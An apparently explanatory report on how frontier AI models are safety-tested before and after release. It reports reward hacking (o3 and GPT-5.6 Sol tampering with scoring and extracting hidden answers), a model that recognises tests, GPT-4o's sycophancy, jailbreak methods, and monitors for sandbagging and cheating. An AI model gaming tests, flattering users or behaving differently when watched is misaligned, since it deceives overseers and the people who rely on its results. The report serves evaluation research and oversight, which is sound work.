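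A developer can also add a few pages to an existing card. OpenAI did this in May 2025, when it moved Operator to a version of o3, and again in September 2026 for "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI (2026) lists the second addition in the change log of Astra's card. OpenAI could have done the same for o3-pro and GPT-5.4 Pro with little extra work.

### A more capable sibling has already been tested

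Google often releases a large "Pro" model and then a faster, cheaper "Flash" model from the same family. (Google's Pro models are separate models, unlike OpenAI's.) When it released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, it did not repeat its tests for severe risks. Its argument in the model card has four steps:

1. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it had not reached any of the company's thresholds for severe risk, which it calls "critical capability levels".
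2. Gemini 3 Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro.
3. A less capable model is unlikely to reach a level that a more capable one has not reached.
4. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore unlikely to reach any critical level, and Google can release it on the strength of the Pro results.

If the tests underestimated Gemini 3 Pro, the mistake carries over to the assessment of Flash. In weapons-related areas, Google fully tested an earlier version of Pro, used those results to judge the final Pro, and then used that judgment to assess Flash.

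The third step is the weakest, because "less capable" describes an average over many skills, and a model that is weaker on average can be stronger at the skill that matters. For example, in its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI gave its models 30 attempts to break into each of five simulated computer networks. Without help, the main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did not break into any of them. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini broke into one of them twice, and with hints it became the first model to solve a harder scenario based on an online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model usually stopped working sooner. It did not consider either model a significant cyber risk, but testing only the larger one would have led it to underestimate what the GPT-5 models could do.

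The inference also fails if the larger model was only just below a level, because the smaller one could then cross it with a small advantage in the relevant skill. It doesn't apply at all to behaviour or safeguards, because a less capable model may be easier to jailbreak. Google DeepMind tested these separately for Gemini 3 Flash, using automated tests and specialists who tried to provoke harmful answers, and reported that the model was safer overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google therefore skipped only part of the evaluation, whereas OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

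The argument was harder to defend for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google launched on 19 May 2026. The newsletter writer handyai criticised Google for launching it without a safety card or a date for one. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) that month. The card has no exact date, so the criticism may have been right on launch day, but the card came out at most 12 days later. The writer also faulted Google for not classifying the model under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy.

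Google could no longer say that Gemini 3.5 Flash was simply weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model whose safety results it was relying on. In scores listed by handyai, Flash beat Pro by 76.2% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, and by 57.9% to 43.0% on a test of financial research. Pro was still ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, by 44.4% to 40.2%, and on ARC-AGI-2.

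Google adapted the second step in the new card. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Flash "excels at agents and coding" but said that it had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to severe risks compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This claim is harder to support than a general ranking because it requires some testing of Flash itself. Google ran extra cybersecurity tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached its early-warning threshold in that area, and it found that Flash was still below the critical level. Cybersecurity was a sensible choice for a model that had improved most at coding and acting as an agent. But the card doesn't include the test scores, so readers can't see how close Flash came to the critical level.

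The argument is far more convincing for specialised models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a model card published in August 2026, covers three models that translate or transcribe speech. For these, Google relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its two most capable models at the time. An attacker has little reason to use a transcription model when stronger general models are available. Google said its assessments had found no meaningful new dangerous capabilities, but it did not describe the assessments. By then it was also testing a Flash model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, directly and using the results to draw conclusions about other models.

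### Public use is how developers learn about risks

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in stages and learning from each one. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all mental tasks, to arrive in a single leap. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because real use exposes misuse that nobody thought to test for and gradual release gives society time to adapt.

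OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports the idea. In spring 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily), and soon withdrew it. OpenAI then built a measure of sycophancy from conversations like those its users have and trained GPT-5 against it. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The company learned something useful from the release, but to the detriment of the people who had used the flawed version.

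However, developers can learn such lessons without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what the company learned from a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It found the failures behind this conclusion while a limited number of its staff were using the model under monitoring. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access after trying new safeguards. OpenAI also called testing before deployment "essential", so even its account of iterative deployment doesn't support skipping those tests.

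Developers also learn more from a release if they have tested the model first, because they can compare what they expected with what happened. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that the share of replies with forbidden sexual content would be 0.07%, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It can check that forecast against real use, though it could not properly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method in the meantime.

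Critics responded to OpenAI's essay as soon as it appeared. Mowshowitz praised its clarity in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions. Nolan (2025) collected other objections in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be that similar. OpenAI partly concedes this in the essay, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that harmful abilities could reach the public before developers had dealt with them.

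Nolan also noted that OpenAI had not mentioned staged deployment, in which a developer widens access step by step and evaluates the model along the way. In the essay, OpenAI doesn't use the term but writes that it may limit riskier future models to trusted users or constrained settings. For GPT-5.6, it described starting with strict safeguards and loosening them as it learned from use. This cautious form of iterative deployment does not suit open-weight models, because the developer must be able to tighten access again.

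OpenAI's essay presents its handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when it held back the full model for months over fears of misuse, as a product of the old belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Brundage, who worked on that release, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, consistent with iterative deployment. He feared that the essay would put the burden of proof on people who wanted to delay a model by requiring them to produce "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", while the company would otherwise "just keep shipping". Under such a rule, a developer that had not finished its tests would have less evidence of danger and so less reason to wait.

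## How long do outside evaluators get before release, and what does a short window rule out?

External evaluators usually get between three working days and three weeks with a new model before its release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most systemic risks and most kinds of test. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, describes the same minimum as "often necessary" for substantially new systems. Of the models with published dates, only GPT-5 had a window close to that long.

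### The documented windows

The newsletter writer miclchen gathered these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected, so the original documents are better evidence where they give the timing, as they do for three of the models below. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) gives the length of METR's work on o3, and METR published a day-by-day timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reported the same dates for GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's system card.

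| Model and release date | Evaluator | Window | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First access on 10 July; three weeks of work | 15, within a period of 20 | miclchen |
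| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | From 22 September | at most 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 4 November to a draft report on 14 November | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 | miclchen |
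| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | SecureBio; OpenAI |

An evaluator who gets access a week before launch may spend less than a week testing. The American centre's week with Opus 4.5, for example, included "at least 2–3 days" of attempts to break the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues put the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week for both the UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

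METR first received a version of GPT-5 exactly 20 weekdays before the release. It worked on the evaluation for three weeks, and it is unclear whether it still had access in the fourth week. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that more access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". Three months later, METR's window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about half as long. The shorter window is easier to defend because METR could build on its earlier work and was checking whether the new model was a small step beyond GPT-5.

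The table includes only disclosed windows, so it can't show what is normal in the industry. Disclosure of these windows has not clearly improved. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described in detail the access OpenAI gave it, but not how long that access lasted.

It is also hard to say whether windows have become shorter. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. Its outside testers for GPT-4o worked from early March to late June 2024, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May and another six after it. But these periods cover whole groups who tried successive versions of a model, and one tester may have had only a few days.

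### How evaluators spend the time

Evaluators first have to get their tests running. Tests of how well a model works on its own need a scaffold, which is software that gives the model a task, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked a setting that METR's scaffold normally relies on, so the model used more tokens at each step. METR therefore raised its limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had ever allowed. METR also sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained the model and whether anything might make the results misleading. OpenAI answered the most critical ones five days later, more than halfway through the period before METR's draft report.

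The next step is elicitation, the search for the prompts, tools and scaffold that get the best performance from the model. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which seemed to perform worse than METR's, but it could not run both on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison was rough. For o3, METR used only simple scaffolds. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it tested the model "in a relatively short time" and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

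Evaluators then have to find out why the model failed. Some failures are unrelated to ability, such as when a task is broken or the model misunderstands the format for calling a tool. When METR tested a version of o1 in 2024, it estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably of this kind, even after it had adapted its scaffold. That figure comes from OpenAI's system card for o1, which Mowshowitz discusses in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. An evaluator who stops at this point will report a low score that is weak evidence of what the model can do.

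With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had time to look into some of these failures. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate for this model was 2 hours and 42 minutes. The estimate rose to 3 hours and 28 minutes after METR read through failed attempts and left out seven faulty tasks. METR pointed out that this procedure biases the estimate upwards, because it looked for faults only where the model had failed.

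After debugging, the evaluator repeats each test, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Finally, the evaluator interprets the results, which includes checking whether the model's successes are real. METR used an automated monitor to search 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 attempts, and METR's staff confirmed 14 after reading them. Counting these 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon by about an hour.

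GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a result. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
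| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged the model's level partly from other test scores that OpenAI shared and from the general trend in AI progress. With more time, METR might have been able to repair and rerun the tasks, but it did not say a lack of time was the problem.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. They can still use ready-made tests and simple attempts to misuse the model, which tend to find only obvious problems.

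Eight days with GPT-5.5 gave SecureBio time to run four ready-made sets of biology questions, repeating most of them at least ten times. On its 322-question virology test, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, with an uncertainty of only 0.3 percentage points, and beat every human expert who had taken it. Three of SecureBio's scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model and found that harmless-sounding explanations sometimes weakened its refusals. But SecureBio did not systematically test the safeguards against jailbreaks, so it could not say whether a determined user would get past them.

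A short window limits human analysis more than automated testing. An evaluator can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, but it takes longer to read the answers, work out why an attack nearly succeeded and devise a better one. A few days may be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but evaluators can't conclude that it lacks one without seriously trying to elicit it.

### The odds of missing a rare behaviour

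Charnock and colleagues use "false negative" to mean a dangerous capability that tests fail to detect. Tests can also miss bad behaviour, and simple arithmetic shows how easily.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100 runs of a test. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all show nothing harmful is 0.99 to the power *n*. An evaluator would therefore miss the behaviour about 60% of the time with 50 runs, and about 5% of the time with 300. If the behaviour occurs only once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator who does 300 runs will miss it 74% of the time, and needs about 3,000 runs to reduce that to 5%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would produce a great many cases in a product with millions of users.

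Real evaluations often have few runs. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in three fictional scenarios that give a model a motive to leak information, blackmail someone or let a person die. The model never took the harmful action in ten runs of each scenario. This is encouraging, but ten runs without the harmful action are good evidence only against a behaviour that would appear in about a quarter of runs or more. If a behaviour appeared in 1 in 100 runs, ten runs would miss it about 90% of the time. METR used these runs mainly to study the model's reasoning, and it warned that its sample was too small for confident conclusions.

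The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises the behaviour every time it occurs. METR used an automated monitor to look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and that monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial. At that detection rate, 300 runs would miss a 1-in-100 behaviour about 9% of the time instead of 5%, and getting back to 5% would take about 380 runs.

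Choosing and designing tests can matter more than repeating them, and a short window leaves evaluators little time for design. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all its attempts, but the rate varied by task. In one task, where the model had to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. If the true rate in that task was about one in five, 24 attempts would almost certainly reveal the cheating. An evaluator who had left that task out might have run hundreds of others and seen little cheating.

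### When deeper access matters more than time

The model's refusals also limited SecureBio's results, and extra days would not have fixed that. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block biological content, but the model was still trained to refuse such requests. In a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. A version without that training would have helped more than another week of testing.

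In their taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues place "grey-box" access between prompt-only access and full access to a model's internals. A grey-box evaluator can retrain the model on their own examples, or see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Retraining can bring out abilities that the model's safety training hides. With the probabilities, evaluators can make more precise estimates from fewer runs, which partly makes up for a short window.

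They combine access, information and time into three levels, which they think correspond to different standards in the EU Code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, including versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
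| 2 | Also retraining and probabilities | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Models with significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | Also full access to internals | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the results |

Nearly every evaluation in the table of windows got less time than even Charnock and colleagues' lowest level, which they intend for minor updates. Companies have been more generous with access than with time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. It also told METR about cases where the model had misbehaved inside the company.

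Information from the developer can also save evaluators time. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR wrote that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made it more confident that the GPT-5 results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. An evaluator could spend weeks trying to establish this from outside. But METR did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances, so its conclusions depended partly on the company's word.

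Charnock and colleagues say that the different kinds of access are not fully interchangeable. An evaluator with only a few days will not get through hundreds of pages of internal results, and one given access to a model's internals needs time to use it. But a longer window may delay the release.

### Why Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, leaving Apollo at most eight weekdays before the launch. miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated it had less time than the dates suggest.

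According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often said it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not behave well elsewhere, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial new experiments. It expected these to take "a significant amount of time" and decided not to give a formal assessment.

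Apollo needed time to develop different tests, and it would have had to start before it knew whether they would work. Another two weeks with the existing tests would not have solved its problem, because Apollo would only have measured very precisely how Opus 4.6 behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

Apollo declined to publish its preliminary results on Opus 4.6, making clear that its work was not evidence for or against the model's safety. If it had published them with a warning, as evaluators often do, readers might have taken the absence of flagrant misbehaviour as a pass. Anthropic disclosed the decision and released the model anyway, relying on its own tests and those of other evaluators. A count of the outside organisations with early access to the model would still include Apollo.

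### Testing one version and releasing another

In December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model. It had offered a preview version, o1-preview, since September. Readers of the system card noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own tests. The analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had weakened the model to make it cheaper or faster to run. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said instead that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions than the released model.

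Roon argued that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. Results from a weaker version are poor evidence for that purpose, because the improved model may succeed at a dangerous task that the earlier checkpoint failed by misunderstanding instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its results were a lower bound on the risk, but a developer needs some idea of the upper bound to certify a model as safe.

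Mowshowitz had drafted an analysis of the card before learning of the mismatch. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had no substantive answer two days later. METR also had an earlier checkpoint, though Mowshowitz had assumed that it, at least, had tested the final o1. The American and British government institutes tested o1 before its release too. In their joint report, they called their findings preliminary and "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

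Evaluators have continued to receive unfinished versions. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3, and SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the model OpenAI released. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model, which would show whether the difference mattered. But OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly the version can change during a short window:

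- On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November it received another.
- On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
- On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a draft report.

The results in METR's published report date from after the warning, except where it refers to an early checkpoint. METR had only two days to collect new results for the draft and five more before the release. It could still use its work from the previous week, when it had connected its scaffold and examined failures on the early checkpoint. But an evaluator without ready-made tests would have had little chance of starting again in the seven days before release.

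A longer window can increase the mismatch between the version tested and the version released. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before its release, so a version provided at the start may be quite different from the product. The developer can avoid this by providing an early version for setup and debugging, then the final version for the actual evaluation runs. The evaluator still needs access to the model for the full 20 days, but needs the final version for only part of that time.

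The same problem arises with safeguards, which developers can change without retraining the model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI addressed a weakness in its safeguards against cyberattacks. It said that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final setup blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that setup. It concludes that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release. That slightly overstates the case, because SecureBio and the American centre had tested the model's biological capabilities. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the final cyber safeguards.

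### Time pressure inside the company

Developers' own staff face tight schedules too. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outside testers had started work on GPT-4o in March, so a long testing period can still end in a rush to assess the model the company is about to release.

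In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days for tests that had previously taken months, and that some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and disputed that it was compromising on safety. The report relied largely on unnamed sources, but METR's public complaint about o3 supports the claim that time was short.

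OpenAI is partly right about automation. METR's monitor reduced 385 attempts to 27 that a person needed to read, which must have saved days of work. Automation helps less when the tests themselves are wrong, as Apollo found with Opus 4.6, or when experts disagree about what a result means.

McCaslin and colleagues cite both newspaper reports to explain why they proposed the STREAM standard. They argue that commercial schedules put pressure on the people who conduct and review dangerous-capability tests, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. Under the standard, developers should report how long they allowed for interpreting results, any notable disagreements over what the results mean, and what evidence would have proved their conclusions wrong.

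For some models, outsiders can estimate the most time a developer could have had to consider an evaluator's findings before release. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release. OpenAI had METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 for six days before launch, and METR's draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for five days, including a weekend. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before that model's release, which gave OpenAI more time to change its plans in response to a serious finding. Outsiders can't tell from these dates how many days OpenAI's staff spent considering the findings, or whether the company had already set a launch date when it received them.

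## What can independent researchers test once a model is out?

Most people who study AI models never get an access window, so release is their first chance to test a model.

One advantage of testing after release is that researchers can test the version people are using, with its real filters and instructions, rather than the earlier checkpoints that METR and SecureBio have often had to test. Far more researchers can also take part than a developer could invite. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released models. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Others removed a model's safety training by using companies' own fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model further.

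Independent researchers also choose their own questions and don't need the developer's permission to publish. Longpre and colleagues argue that a company that picks its own evaluators has a conflict of interest. They also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes.

METR lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 12 as partnerships and three as having "no company involvement". The three reports without company involvement all cover Chinese models with published weights. METR may have had other reasons for choosing these models, but closed models are much harder to study without the developer's help.

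### What a closed model hides

When the British and American government institutes compared models' hacking skills in July 2026, they tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions have these safeguards on (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), so an independent researcher who repeated the test would learn what an ordinary customer can get the model to do today, but not what someone could do after getting around the safeguards.

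Outsiders often can't tell which part of the system refused a request. A filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the website may have cut the answer short. Some limits may not be visible. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 under a policy that would have secretly limited its usefulness for developing other AI models. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company apologised after researchers protested, and said it would make the limits visible. Under the original policy, a researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have recorded a weak result without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

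Developers also hide most of the model's reasoning from the public, though this reasoning can show whether the model is cheating or suspects it is being tested. A researcher can ask the model to summarise its reasoning in its answer, but cannot check whether the summary is accurate.

Cost also limits independent testing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, puts the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated network at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The institute usually makes ten attempts per model, so running this test on one model costs about $850. Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send, and sometimes run out of capacity. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI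 strategy is changing the race*.

A developer can update a closed model without changing its name, or withdraw it, while a study is under way, and nobody can then repeat the earlier tests. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT after ten months. Researchers make this worse when they don't record exactly what they used. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, checked the titles and abstracts of medical studies that named a model family. About two thirds of the studies gave enough detail there to identify the system, but only half of the randomised trials did.

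### Permission to test

A company's terms of use may also forbid the research. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that terms written to stop misuse also barred much safety research, including attempts at jailbreaking. Companies could close a researcher's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

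It is hard to know how much research these rules prevented. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. They drew on conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, which left out anyone the rules had scared off.

They proposed that companies make two promises, modelled on the protection that many firms give to people who look for security flaws:

- Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. They would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
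- Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend such researchers' accounts. If it did so by mistake, it would offer a transparent appeal and restore their access.

One objection is that a researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon sends the same requests as someone who wants the weapon. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, with access keys that make misuse traceable. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could examine account suspensions afterwards. Advance approval seems better suited to the most dangerous subjects, where a harmful answer can do damage before anyone reviews the account. Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal law, which only governments can change. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the idea to American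 policymakers, noting that Congress encourages protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a system for passing each report to everyone the flaw affects. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

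### What developers have adopted

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI has since added a reward programme, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, for risks that are not conventional security flaws. But ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks unless a researcher shows a direct path to harm and OpenAI agrees to consider the case.

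OpenAI runs separate campaigns for jailbreaks on dangerous subjects, which researchers must apply to join. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak, one that works across all the biology questions in the challenge. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026, after which only GPT-5.6 was in scope.

Anthropic has a similar division. Its general bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, though people can report them by email. Researchers can apply to the separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher has acted in good faith, the exact wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. It now adds that it will generally presume good faith if people follow its policy.

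The closest thing to a shared safe harbour comes from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard terms that any AI company can adopt. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt them promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else does. HackerOne explains that the terms cover only the adopting company's own systems, so a researcher who tests a product built on another firm's model may be only partly protected. It is unclear how many leading developers have adopted the terms. In May 2026, HackerOne's record of a disclosure programme run by Anthropic (2026) showed the ordinary security safe harbour in force, but the field for the AI version was blank. Anthropic had already closed that programme, so the blank field is weak evidence about its current position.

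So far, developers have been more willing to pay for reports of flaws than to let researchers test freely. Bounties get flaws fixed, but when the company chooses the subject and participants and controls what they may publish, the work is closer to external evaluation than to independent research.

### Testing without a system card

In early 2026, two researchers evaluating Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, wanted to compare it with GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which was helping them, ran the tests on the far more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro instead, and the researchers accidentally spent $6,000. Pro did much better than they had expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored around 78% without tools, about the same as Opus 4.6 with tools.

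*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* found no published result to check its benchmark run against, because OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not cover the Pro version, whose safety OpenAI judged from tests of the ordinary model. The paper estimates that the public had access to the leading model for sensitive biology work for at least two months, from 11 December 2025 to the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and that most safety researchers hadn't noticed. One run of one benchmark is weak evidence for that estimate, and a model that reads scientific figures well won't necessarily help anyone make a weapon. But a system card covering the Pro version could have settled much of the question at no cost to outside researchers.

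A card gives an independent researcher a score to reproduce. If the researcher's score differs from the developer's, one of the tests may be faulty or the model versions may not match, and either is worth knowing. Developers rarely publish all the settings needed for an exact repeat, but even a rough baseline can reveal a large error. A card also lists what the developer has already tested, so researchers with little money can work on the gaps. Without that list, they may pay to repeat work the company finished months earlier, or assume someone has tested for a risk when nobody has.

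CAISI, the American government centre, had a baseline when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It drew on its own tests and the results Z.ai had reported.

The two researchers suggested that a team of one to three people, working without the developer, keep a set of existing tests ready and run them whenever a major model appeared without a substantial card. They proposed starting with four tests, covering practical biology, virology, attacks on blockchain software, and misbehaviour such as scheming. They expected cost to be the main obstacle but reported early interest from possible funders. Such a team could produce a baseline within days, though it would have to test a closed model with its public safeguards in place.

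### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many of these obstacles disappear. Researchers can run the model on their own machines, where no provider can change the model, watch what they do or suspend their access. They also have white-box access, which lets them retrain the model to remove its refusals. Anyone else can do the same, and AISI warns that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users or improve the filters. If researchers then find a serious danger, they can only warn people.

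METR has tested several open-weight models without their developers' involvement. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), published on 12 February, found that V3 could work independently about as well as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), published on 5 March, R1 did only slightly better than V3 and roughly matched the best models of September 2024.

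On 27 June 2025, METR reported on six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks. The newest, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had a time horizon of about 31 minutes, compared with 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released six weeks earlier. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. The estimate for R1-0528 is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 13 to 64 minutes, and METR spent only about one workday per model on elicitation.

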